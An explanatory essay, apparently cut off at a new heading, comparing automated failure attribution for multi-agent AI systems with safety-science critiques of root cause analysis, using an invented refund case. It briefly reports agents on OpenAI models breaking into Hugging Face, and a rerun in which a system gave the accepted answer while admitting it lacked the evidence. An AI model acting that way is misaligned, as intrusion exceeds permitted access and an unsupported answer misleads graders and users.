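# The safety-science critique of root-cause analysis, applied to AI agent failures

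## A failed agent run and the terms for analysing it

Failure attribution is the practice of working out which part of a system made it fail. For systems of AI agents, the term has come to mean, more narrowly, reading the log of a failed run and naming one agent and one step as the origin of the failure. Since 2025 researchers have been building software to do this automatically. The practice resembles root cause analysis, a family of investigation methods that began in factories and later spread to hospitals, and may be open to the same objections. Safety scientists, who study accidents in aviation, medicine and heavy industry, have long argued that failures in complex systems seldom have one root cause, and that searching for one tends to end in blaming whoever was closest to the failure. Whether this criticism applies to AI agents depends partly on evidence and partly on what people want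 to know when they ask for "the cause".

### Agents, traces and attribution

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment service and using the results to decide what to do next. A multi-agent system divides the task among several agents that pass work to one another. One such system, Magentic-One, has five agents with different specialisms, such as operating a web browser or finding files on a computer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a test case. Research on attribution usually assumes that the agents take turns, so that exactly one acts at each step.

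The record of a run is its trace. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines it as the "end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls, and reasoning steps". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives much the same definition and distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its trace that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. So a trace is good evidence of what the agents did and said, but weaker evidence of everything else.

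Reading traces by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed automated attribution as a research problem, collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems and had three experts mark the responsible agent and step in each. This took the experts about 84 hours in total, partly because the trace often did not contain enough information to decide. When a browsing agent failed to bring back a fact, for example, the expert had to visit the website to check whether the fact was there.

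Most later work gives software the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) counts an attribution as correct when it identifies the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail. *ASCon* (2026) is less strict. It describes attribution as finding the "who, when and why" of a failure, and it allows several faulty agents in one run, each with its own faulty steps.

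### The refund example

In this invented example, a company owes a customer a $420 refund and leaves the work to four AI agents and a human reviewer. Step 1 is the customer's message. At step 2, the intake agent turns the message into a payment request but writes $4,200. At step 3, the policy agent looks up the refund limit and quotes $5,000 from an outdated file that nobody retired; the current limit is $500. At step 4, the checking agent passes the request because its instructions tell it only to compare the amount with the quoted limit. At step 5, the payment agent, whose credentials have no payment cap, pays. The human reviewer could still halt the transfer but misses it among 300 approvals a day, about one every minute and a half in an eight-hour shift. The company loses $3,780.

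Changing any one of five conditions would have prevented the loss.

| Condition | A change that would have sufficed | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent wrote $4,200 | Copying the amount correctly | The wrong figure, next to the customer's message |
| The policy agent quoted a $5,000 limit | Retiring the outdated file | The quoted limit, with no sign that it had lapsed |
| The checking agent compared the amount only with that limit | An instruction to check the amount against the order | The comparison, and the instruction if the log includes the agents' prompts |
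| The payment agent's credentials had no cap | A $500 cap | A successful payment |
| The reviewer saw 300 approvals a day | A workload that left time to look at each one | At most, one approval |

Someone reading only the trace would see a wrong number at step 2, followed by three agents that each did roughly what it was set up to do. The trace does not include the outdated file, the missing cap or the reviewer's other 299 approvals.

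Even among attribution researchers, the choice of step depends on the definition. If the culprit is the earliest mistake, it is the intake agent's slip at step 2. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for attribution tools, instead uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. The slip at step 2 did not make the loss inevitable, because a different check or an alert reviewer could still have prevented it. This definition therefore places the failure near the end of the run, around the payment.

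### Root cause analysis and the five whys

ASQ, a quality-management body, defines a root cause as the "highest-level cause" that sets off the whole chain leading to a problem. Its *What is Root Cause Analysis (RCA)?* describes root cause analysis as a collective term for many techniques, and *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis* (Bowie, Skinner and de Wet, 2013) likewise calls it a toolbox. The 2013 paper traces it to engineering, where it was used to find hidden weaknesses in production processes; health services began using it in the 1990s. In one common version, a team identifies the incident, studies how the work normally runs, collects the facts, searches for causes, acts on them and evaluates the results. Practitioners have not always agreed on where the search should stop. In an overview of the method for its staff, NASA noted that its procedures and training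 courses contained multiple definitions of "root cause", so people interpreted the term in many different ways.

The best-known tool for root-cause analysis is the "five whys", which comes from Toyota. Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* reproduces an example from Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system. A machine stopped because an overload blew a fuse. The overload happened because a bearing was poorly lubricated, and the bearing was poorly lubricated because a pump was not pumping enough. The pump was weak because its shaft was worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scraps. A manager who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse and soon have to replace it again.

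The root cause in Ohno's example is a missing part, a condition that existed before the machine stopped rather than something anyone did that day. Attribution software looks instead for an act by an agent during the run. Both practices expect a single answer, but they may well find it in different places. The refund, for example, can be traced through two chains of whys, and every answer in both is true. In the first, the company overpaid because the payment request was for $4,200, the request was for that amount because the intake agent wrote it, and the agent wrote it because it misread or miscopied the amount. The next answer would lie inside a language model, so the questioning more or less stops there. The second chain asks why nothing blocked the overpayment. The checking agent passed the request because the amount was under the quoted limit, the limit came from an outdated file, and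 the file was still in use because nobody had the job of retiring old ones.

In *The problem with '5 whys'* (2016), Alan Card, a specialist in healthcare safety, made the same point with a hospital case in which a drug was given to the wrong patient. He wrote out several equally reasonable causal chains for it. One ran from an unchecked wristband through a broken wristband printer to poor product design. Another ran from two patients with similar names in the same room, through a shortage of nurses during a norovirus outbreak, to a culture of "just get the job done". He doubted that any two teams would independently arrive at the same results.

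This is an objection to one tool, the five whys, and many people who teach it accept some version of the objection. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reminds users that a problem may have more than one root cause. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) warns against relying on the tool to find the causes of safety incidents arising from complex systems. The wider critiques of root cause analysis challenge the idea that an investigation should end in a root cause at all.

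### Four questions inside the word "cause"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "cause". Someone who asks for the cause of a failure may want to know what happened, what would have prevented it, what is worth changing, or who is accountable for it. Evidence that is enough to answer one of these questions may not be enough to answer the others.

What happened is a matter of record, and most of it is in the trace. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the final failure symptom, the point at which the bad outcome becomes visible, from the decisive step that led to it. In the refund case, the symptom is a transfer of $4,200 when only $420 was owed. An analyst can describe what happened by working back from the transfer and listing every step, without singling any of them out.

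To find what would have prevented the failure, an investigator has to imagine the run going differently. The usual tool is the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without a given event or condition. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment discrimination case, describes the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The opinion adds that events often have several but-for causes. If a car crash happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, each lapse may count as a but-for cause. By this test the refund loss has at least five causes, and the test gives no way to rank them because they all pass it equally. It also includes conditions that nobody would call a fault, such as the customer's request for the money, without which the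 company would not have lost $3,780.

A contributing factor has a looser definition. Annex 13 to the convention that governs civil aviation, which sets the international rules for investigating air accidents, defines it as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Investigators don't have to show that the accident would certainly not have happened without it. The reviewer's workload would normally count as a contributing factor. With 100 approvals a day instead of 300, the reviewer would have had a better chance of noticing the extra zero, but an investigator could not honestly claim more than that. The table shows a stronger effect only because the example stipulates it.

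Deciding what to change means looking at future runs. The choice depends on the effort a change takes and the likelihood of other failures, which the but-for test ignores. Card argues that the deepest cause need not be the best place to intervene. If nurses could not administer a drug without first checking the wristband, the broken printer and everything behind it would no longer matter for that kind of accident. A cap on the payment agent's credentials would similarly stop any refund above $500, whatever had gone wrong earlier. It would not stop a $42 refund that an agent wrote up as $420, but a check against the order would catch both. Some attribution researchers disagree. *DCFA* (2026) defends the search for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, on the ground that it is the most actionable point for repair. That may be right for a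 developer tuning one agent's prompt, but it needs an argument, because an early error is not necessarily easy or useful to fix.

Who must answer for the failure depends on who had which duties, so the list of causes does not settle it. The intake agent cannot repay $3,780, and no explanation it gives an auditor would discharge the company's responsibility. The people who might have to answer include the reviewer, the manager who set the reviewer's workload, whoever issued credentials without a cap, and whoever should have been maintaining the policy files. The fact that the failure had several causes does not excuse any of them. In *Bostock*, the Court held that an employer could not escape liability just by citing another factor that contributed to its decision.

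Aviation has long tried to keep this last question apart from the others, with mixed success. Annex 13 states that identifying a cause does not imply fault or liability. *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), by IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that readers draw the implication anyway. IFALPA says that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes" in a report of hundreds of pages, and it wants "contributing factors" to replace the word throughout. *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), a paper by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, records that some states welcomed the change because "cause" sounds exclusive. Others wanted to keep the word, saying that establishing a cause guides prevention, that some national laws require one, and that without an official cause other parties would supply their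 own, possibly wrong ones. The compromise wording, "causes and/or contributing factors", still appears in the description of final reports in IFALPA's 2026 summary, *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*.

### The dispute

Much of the work on automated attribution implies that the cause of the lost $3,780 was "the intake agent, step 2". The figure at step 2 was wrong, nothing had gone wrong before it, and correcting it would have made every later weakness harmless on that occasion. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) states the assumption directly: "only one early decision introduces the error that ultimately causes task failure". Critics from safety science would say that this answer misunderstands what a failure is. They would argue that slips like an extra zero are common in any large operation, and that an analysis should explain the combination of conditions that let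 this one through. *Multiple Systemic Contributors versus Root Cause* makes this argument about a 2013 spacewalk in which a leaking spacesuit nearly drowned an astronaut, comparing NASA's root cause analysis with an account of several contributors that combined. The critics could also point out that the guidelines Zhang and colleagues gave their experts told them to settle on one agent even if no agent had made an obvious mistake, so each failure in the dataset was bound to be blamed on a single agent. Both sides can accept every row of the table above, but they disagree about whether picking one row reports a fact about the run or a decision by the person who picked it.

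## The case for finding one decisive error

Researchers who build attribution tools argue that naming one step is more than a choice when it follows from a test anyone can repeat. The test is to correct one action in the failed run, leave everything before it unchanged, and see whether the run now succeeds. They also want a single answer because whoever repairs the system needs to know where to begin.

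### What a developer wants from an attribution

Developers usually improve a multi-agent system by running it on test tasks with known answers, working out why some tasks fail, changing something and running it again. The test score shows how often the system fails, but not what to change. Working out why tasks fail is the slow part, and Zhang and colleagues want to automate it.

The original error is easier to find in conventional programs, because they often stop with an error message close to the fault. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts this with agents, which can fail silently. A wrong decision at step 7 may come to light only at step 50, after many other decisions have been based on it. A developer who reads backwards from the end sees the consequences first and may well repair one of those instead of the original error.

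The records of failed runs can also be very long. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs on long tasks, and the median record was 286,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They also cite the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators worked through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

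An attribution also determines who should fix the failure. Raj and colleagues assign each root cause to a component. If the model is at fault, the remedy is further training. If the fault lies in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, engineers should redesign the harness. If the test environment or the program that grades the answers is broken, the agent needs no repair. Sending a failure to the wrong team wastes money and can lead to unnecessary changes.

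Looking for one decisive error can make sense even when a failure has several causes, provided that one place is a better start than the others. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* accordingly treats attribution as something developers do to help them make repairs. This modest claim is easier to defend than the assumption, common in the same literature, that a single early decision caused the failure.

### From a failed run to one agent and one step

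Zhang and colleagues turned the but-for test into a formal definition. They start from the system, M, which has a set of agents N, a set of states S that the world can be in, and a set of actions A from which each agent can take some. A rule P gives the probability of the next state once an agent has acted, and a schedule φ fixes which agent acts at each step. A run is then a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

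This trace is idealised because it contains the full state of the world at every step, which a real log captures only in part. A function Z scores the run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the system failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded.

Next comes the imagined repair. Take a pair (i, t), where agent i acted at step t, and suppose that someone judges the action a mistake. Replace it with a correct action. Every step before t stays as it was, and the actions after t change to fit. Call the resulting trajectory τ′. An indicator, Δ, records whether the replacement rescued the run:

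Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

A pair that scores 1 is a decisive error. The set C(τ) collects all the decisive errors in the run, and there may be several. Zhang and colleagues then take the one with the smallest t as the principal cause. Since exactly one agent acts at each step, the earliest step always belongs to exactly one agent, and the procedure gives a single answer whenever C has anything in it. (C can be empty, if no single correction would have saved the run.)

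For the refund, let Z = 1 if the company pays out more than it owes. If the intake agent's $4,200 at step 2 is replaced with $420, the policy agent still quotes the outdated $5,000 limit, the checking agent still compares the amount with that limit, and the payment agent pays $420. The company then pays no more than it owes, so Z = 0 and (intake agent, 2) belongs to C.

C may contain other pairs too, since a different action by the policy, checking or payment agent would also have prevented the loss. These pairs count only if those three agents made mistakes, and a fair reader could say that the agents followed their instructions. Whether C has one member or four, its earliest pair is the intake agent at step 2.

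The formula could never have returned two of the conditions that mattered most, the missing payment cap and the reviewer's workload. It changes one action and holds the system M fixed. The missing cap is a fact about M, since a cap would alter which actions the payment agent can take or what happens when it takes them. An analyst could add the reviewer to the model as a fifth participant, and the missed transfer could then enter C at step 6. The workload of 300 approvals a day could not, because it is not something that anyone does at a particular step. Even a perfect implementation of the definition, run on a complete trace, would return only an agent's mistaken action.

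Developers who accept the answer still have to change M, perhaps by rewriting the intake agent's prompt or giving it a stronger model. The definition covers only a corrected action in one past run, so it gives them no assurance that the changed agent will take the corrected action next time.

The earliest-error rule is itself a convention, but it has a reason. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* separates the step that introduces an error from later steps that pass it on, and correcting the later ones would leave the source in place. The inevitability rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* takes account of roles. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier responsible for catching such errors lets it through, the rule attributes the failure to the verifier, because the run was recoverable until then. Even this rule would probably not attribute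 the failure to the refund's checking agent, since its instructions never asked it to compare the amount with the order.

### What "checkable" requires

The but-for test is appealing because two people who disagree about a cause can, in principle, settle the matter by experiment. But they must first decide what happens after the correction, and different choices can lead them to different causes.

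In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the later actions adjust "to ensure correctness" after a mistake is corrected. Read literally, this makes almost any first mistake decisive, because the definition assumes that everything after the correction goes right. *Error-Propagation Modeling* instead lets the run continue from the corrected step, so later agents can still make mistakes. A third option is to correct one step and keep all the later ones unchanged. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions through several rounds of document search, shows that this can identify the wrong step as the cause. Correcting the true early cause may not change the final answer, because a later step still carries the corrupted information, while correcting that later step restores the answer.

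The same thing happens in the refund case. If we change step 2 to $420 and freeze the rest, the payment agent still sends $4,200, so the intake agent drops out of C and the payment agent becomes the culprit. Freezing is an odd way to imagine repairing a live system, so this is a weak objection to blaming the intake agent. Still, it shows that a but-for claim is incomplete without a rule for what happens in the later steps.

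Letting the run continue after a correction introduces chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A single successful rerun may therefore have nothing to do with the correction. DoVer, one of several methods that *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) reviews, accepts a correction if it succeeds in two of three replays, which is a low bar for a system that sometimes succeeds without any correction.

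Who&When Pro, a 2026 benchmark, offers the cleanest version of the test. It plants an error in a run that had succeeded and replays the run with the same system. If the run now fails, the planted error is known to be the cause, so attribution software can be scored against labels that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Raj and colleagues count more than 12,000 labelled runs in the set, with an average of only 7.5 steps. The benchmark is weaker evidence about ordinary failures, because a run with one planted error contains a decisive error by construction.

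Reporting only one error also discards information that the test has already produced. If any one of several corrections would have rescued the run, C contains all of them, but the earliest-error rule keeps only the first. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes reporting the smallest sets of repairs that work. Developers could then see whether the repairs are alternatives, as in the refund example, or whether the run needed two of them together.

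### The Who&When benchmark

Most of the published accuracy figures come from Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' set of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. One system, Magentic-One, produced 58 of the failures. The other 126 came from teams of agents that an algorithm called CaptainAgent built, one for each task. The tasks are real-world questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The CaptainAgent runs have at most 10 steps, while the Magentic-One runs have up to 130.

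The three experts divided the failures among themselves and spent about 27 minutes on each. They flagged the answers they doubted, 15% to 30% depending on the expert. The three then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, and each checked another's work. Their final consensus therefore cannot show how often experts would agree if they worked alone. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* measured such agreement on its own 220 failures using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The first-round labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Defenders of attribution can reasonably cite these scores as a sign that experts are seeing something in the trace, even if they often disagree about exactly where it is.

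The Who&When labels do not strictly follow the definition. When several agents made mistakes, the instructions told the experts to choose the agent with the most serious mistake, whereas the definition picks the earliest decisive mistake. Someone might well think that paying out $4,200 unchecked is more serious than getting a digit wrong. The experts also imagined the effect of a correction rather than replaying the run with it. A method's score on Who&When therefore measures its agreement with considered expert opinion about the cause.

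Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, GPT-4o, to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the log contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and reading step by step was best for identifying the step, with 14.2%. Each figure is an average over four settings, covering short and long runs, with and without the model being given the correct answer to the task. Picking a step at random would have scored 11.6% on the same average.

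The methods are close to useless for diagnosing a single failure, but Zhang and colleagues found the totals more useful. On the Magentic-One runs, all three methods and the experts attributed more failures to the web-browsing agent than to any other agent. A developer with dozens of failures could use such totals to decide which agent to work on first, without trusting any individual attribution. Near misses also help a little. When the model read everything at once, its answer fell within five steps of the experts' choice in 43% of the long runs.

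### Accuracy in 2026

Methods have improved a great deal since then. The table compares results on the same 184 failures, all obtained with GPT-4o and without access to the correct answers. The 2025 figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are for EMFA, the method that *Error-Propagation Modeling* introduces.

| Method | Agent correct, short runs | Step correct, short runs | Agent correct, long runs | Step correct, long runs |
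|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once, 2025 | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, 2025 | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| EMFA, 2026 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

EMFA raised the step-level score, weighted by the number of runs, from about 24 of the 184 failures to about 82. It finds the point where the failure became visible, maps which steps used the output of which others, and traces the error back along that map. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. These searches yield at most four candidates, and the model judges, without any replay, whether correcting each one would have saved the run. To break ties, EMFA applies fixed principles about responsibility, such as whether to fault whoever wrote a plan or the agent that carried it out. Some of its gain may therefore come from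 matching the annotators' conventions.

Newer models can do about as well without this machinery. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* reports results for several 2026 models with direct prompting. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of short runs and 35.7% of long ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.0% and 39.3%. These percentages fit samples of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the study probably scored only half of the benchmark. If there were only 28 long runs, one more or one fewer correct answer would change a model's score on them by over three points.

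The same study suggests that prompting leaves some of a model's ability unused. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models, the numbers a model computes while reading the log. For Qwen 7B, the classifier located the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt.

Some of the remaining error comes from incomplete logs. Who&When records what the agents produced but leaves out much of what they received, such as their prompts and the messages visible to them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures from such logs. On the paper's own benchmark, which includes the inputs, the best method that only read the traces identified the agent 65.9% of the time and the step 30.3% of the time, given the correct answers to the tasks. Letting the method rerun the system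 from a suspect step, which is how the definition of a decisive error can be checked, raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

The logs in Who&When are also short by current standards. Raj and colleagues give a median of 2,400 tokens for the CaptainAgent runs. They found that prompting the model to keep looking for unread evidence did not help on these runs, because its first attempt had already covered most of the log. The prompting did help on longer logs, raising GPT-5.5's accuracy at locating the earliest harmful error from 18.2% to 24.2% on one set of research runs with a median of 39,000 tokens. Huo and colleagues, who want companies to rely on attribution, concede that even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the failure point in long runs.

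The best tools identify the same agent as the experts in two-thirds to three-quarters of the Who&When failures, and the same step in fewer than half. That is good enough to rank likely causes, but a developer who changed the system after every diagnosis would often change the wrong thing.

### Does acting on an attribution help?

The practical case for finding one decisive error depends on whether attribution leads to better repairs. Huo and colleagues claim that precise attribution directly predicts the quality of repair. They cite AgentDebug, which restarts a failed run from the identified step with feedback about the error. Direct tests of repair are less common than scores for attribution accuracy. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys 29 attribution methods and marks fewer than half as supporting repair.

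*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports the most favourable result. Its software diagnosed 50 failed runs from Who&When, naming the agent, the step and the reason for each failure. GPT-4o used each diagnosis to write a correction, and the system resumed from the corrected step. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% for random corrections. That 19.5-point advantage over random correction is hard to explain unless the diagnoses contained something useful. However, the sample is small, and because the runs were chosen for having failed, the 15.4% starting rate suggests that some would have succeeded on another attempt anyway.

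*MASIF* (2026) tested whether correcting a suspect step rescues more failed runs than replaying the step unchanged. The researchers restored each failed run to the moment before the step, then continued it once with the original step and once with a correction. The correction rescued substantially more runs in four of the combinations of system and task that they tested. In another, a system solving mathematics problems, the unchanged replay rescued 42.1% of the failures, and the correction brought no clear further benefit. Without the replay for comparison, the researchers could have wrongly credited those rescues to their diagnosis.

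*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports a less encouraging test on 536 failures, comparing full reruns without guidance to full reruns after the system had received criticism of its first attempt. With equal numbers of attempts, the criticism gave no advantage. Rerunning also turned some successes into failures, and in one unguided rerun the system gave the accepted answer while admitting that it lacked the required evidence. These results count against vague feedback more than against attribution, since the reruns started from the beginning instead of targeting a step. But they also show that a successful second attempt is weak evidence that a diagnosis was correct.

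*Repairs for Whom?* raises the further difficulty that a correction may work in testing, when a strong model carries it out, but fail in deployment because a weaker agent, such as the intake agent, cannot follow it.

On balance, the evidence supports the modest claim that correcting a well-chosen step rescues more failed runs than correcting a random one and, in some systems, more than replaying the run unchanged. But these experiments all score another attempt at the same task, and they compare targeted corrections with random corrections, replays and reruns. The owner of the refund system must instead choose between improving the intake agent's prompt and capping the payment agent's credentials, and the test is how next month's refunds turn out.

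### The defence from official guides

An older defence of root cause analysis in general is that critics blame the method for bad investigations, even though official guides have long told investigators to look past the person or component that made the last mistake.

The Health and Safety Executive, Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates immediate, underlying and root causes in its guide *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004). The immediate cause of an injury might be a missing machine guard, and an underlying cause might be supervisors' failure to check machines before starting them. Root causes, according to the guide, are generally failings of management, planning or organisation. It allows for several causes at each level and advises against simply blaming individuals.

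An investigator who followed the guide in the refund case would list the wrong amount as an immediate cause. The missing cap and the checking agent's narrow instruction would probably count as underlying causes. The root causes would include the company's failure to assign anyone to retire old policy files and its decision to send 300 approvals a day to one person. These findings are close to what the critics say an investigation should produce. The evidence from hospitals bears on whether investigators follow such guides in practice.

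The defence is fair, but it does little for automated attribution. Every root cause on that list lies outside C, because none of them is an agent's action during the run. Anyone who cites the Health and Safety Executive against the critics has to accept that "the intake agent, step 2" is at most an immediate cause, where such an investigation begins. The guide also leaves part of the criticism unanswered, because it defines a root cause as an initiating event or failing from which the other causes spring, and systems theorists doubt that complex failures have such a starting point.

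## The systems-theoretic case against a root cause

A search for the initial failing that led to all the other causes treats an accident as a chain of events with a beginning. Safety scientists who reject root causes mostly object to modeling accidents as chains. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) points out that an accident model affects which data investigators collect and which factors they count as causes. An investigator who expects a chain of events will look for those events and may never ask about other factors.

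### Chains and layers

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, gave the chain its most familiar form. In *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931, he compared an accident to five falling dominoes. A person's ancestry and social environment lead to a personal fault, which leads to an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, then an accident, then an injury. Removing one domino stops the fall, and Heinrich advised removing the unsafe act or hazard. Automated attribution has much the same structure, since it looks for the one act whose correction would have stopped everything after it.

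From 1990 onwards the British psychologist James Reason developed a less linear account of accidents, the Swiss cheese model. A system has several layers of defence, each with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people at the scene. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, which designers and managers created earlier. The refund fits the model fairly well, since the narrow check, the missing cap and the overloaded reviewer are all holes. An analyst using the model would look beyond the intake agent.

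Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random. This is slightly unfair to Reason, whose latent conditions come from people's decisions, but it is a fair criticism of how engineers calculate the reliability of layered defences. If a limit check, a payment cap and a reviewer each miss one bad payment in ten, and the misses are independent, one bad payment in a thousand gets past all three. If the cap takes its value from the same outdated file as the limit check, the two fail together, and about one in a hundred gets through.

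Real defences are often linked in this way. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives the example of Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The rig's blowout preventer, a device for sealing the well, had redundant parts for reliability. But design errors could affect those parts together, and commercial and time pressure led to poor maintenance and a decision to delay replacing the batteries.

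The sociologist Charles Perrow broke more sharply with the chain in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He studied systems whose parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, and in which events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. In such systems, he argued, small faults that would be harmless alone will sooner or later combine. The refund system has both properties to some degree. The outdated file is harmful only because the checking agent relies on it, and a day's delay on large refunds would give the reviewer a better chance to step in.

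Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, sums up Perrow's theory as the view that accidents are unwanted but inevitable. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Leveson shares his doubts about chains of events, but she thinks people can prevent losses by designing better controls.

### Where a backward search stops

An analyst who accepts the chain of events still has to decide where it begins. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that finding causes after an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". Every event has earlier events behind it, so the analyst works backwards until reaching one that is familiar enough to serve as an explanation and has a cure the analyst knows how to apply. The search may also stop because the information runs out.

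This helps to explain why investigations have so often ended with the person at the controls. Rasmussen observed that they typically named a pilot, a process operator or a train driver, and that industry then spent heavily on training and safety campaigns. Leveson cites his explanation that it is difficult to continue the search "through" a human being. An investigator can trace a worn shaft back to a missing strainer, but tracing a pilot's mistake further back requires working out what the pilot was thinking.

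Tracing causes back through a language model is at least as hard. An engineer can say little with confidence about why the intake agent wrote $4,200, but knows how to rewrite a prompt, so the analysis stops at the prompt. A security engineer looking at the same loss might stop at the payment agent's credentials, and an operations manager at the reviewer's workload.

Attribution researchers could reply that they fix their stopping rule in advance, so the analyst's habits don't affect the result. This is an advantage, because two people applying the earliest-error rule to the same evidence should get the same answer. But the rule still stops where it does for a practical reason, and since it covers only the agents' actions, it can never stop at the missing cap. Correcting step 2 would in fact have saved the money, but stopping there and calling it the cause is a decision, even if someone made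 it once for all runs.

### Safety as a control problem

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out an alternative, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, one that comes from how the parts of a system interact and that no part has alone. For example, an agent that pays whatever a checker approves may be safe with a good checker and dangerous with a bad one.

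A safety constraint is a limit that a system's behaviour has to stay within, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical reactor. In the refund system, the constraint would be that the company never pays a customer more than it owes. In STAMP, losses occur when the controls on a system fail to enforce such constraints.

The controls form a hierarchy called the control structure. The physical or digital process is at the bottom. Above it are operators and automatic controllers, then managers, company leadership, regulators and legislators. Each level sends instructions, rules or resources to the level below and receives feedback about their effects. Shared values and unwritten habits also control what people do, so Leveson does not mean a rigid chain of command.

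Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. For a person this is a mental model, while in a program it may be a set of variables. Feedback keeps the model up to date, and accidents often follow when feedback is wrong, late or missing. An operator who wrongly thinks the catalyst is already in the reactor may do something dangerous for sensible reasons. Similarly, the checking agent was using a limit of $5,000 when the real limit was $500, and it would have rejected the payment if it had had the right figure.

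Leveson lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The last two examples below are additions to the refund story:

- The controller takes an action that leads to a hazard, as the payment agent did when it sent $4,200.
- The controller does not take an action that safety requires, as when the reviewer did not halt the transfer.
- The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as a halt that arrives after the bank has settled the payment.
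- A continuous action lasts too long or stops too soon, such as a hold on large refunds that expires before anyone has looked at them.

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. Suppose that a customer asks for a $420 refund by email, hears nothing, and asks again by chat. Two copies of the intake agent each write a correct request. The checking agent passes both because each is under the limit, and the payment agent pays both because they passed. The company has lost $420, although every agent did what its instructions required. No agent was assigned to check whether the company had already refunded the order. This run would have no decisive error, so a tool that had to name an agent and a step could not give a correct answer.

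Kroll and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. A model used in American healthcare helped decide which high-risk patients should get extra care, using the cost of their past care as a measure of need. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure was hiding it. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

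Leveson's account allows for decisive errors. She says a root cause is usually defined as an event "whose removal would prevent the final undesirable consequence", which is close to the attribution researchers' own definition, and she treats the chain of events as a special case within STAMP. But she objects to what the chain leaves out. She compares the usual result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which an organisation repairs one symptom after another while the underlying flaws remain. The refund company could perfect its intake agent and still lose money the next day to a false $3,000 claim, because the checking agent would pass anything under $5,000.

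Leveson does allow that, in one sense, every accident has the same root cause, which is that the control structure was inadequate to prevent it. On its own, this is uninformative because it is equally true of a refund error and an oil spill. The useful findings are which controls were inadequate and why, and she designed an investigation method to identify them.

### Working through the refund with CAST

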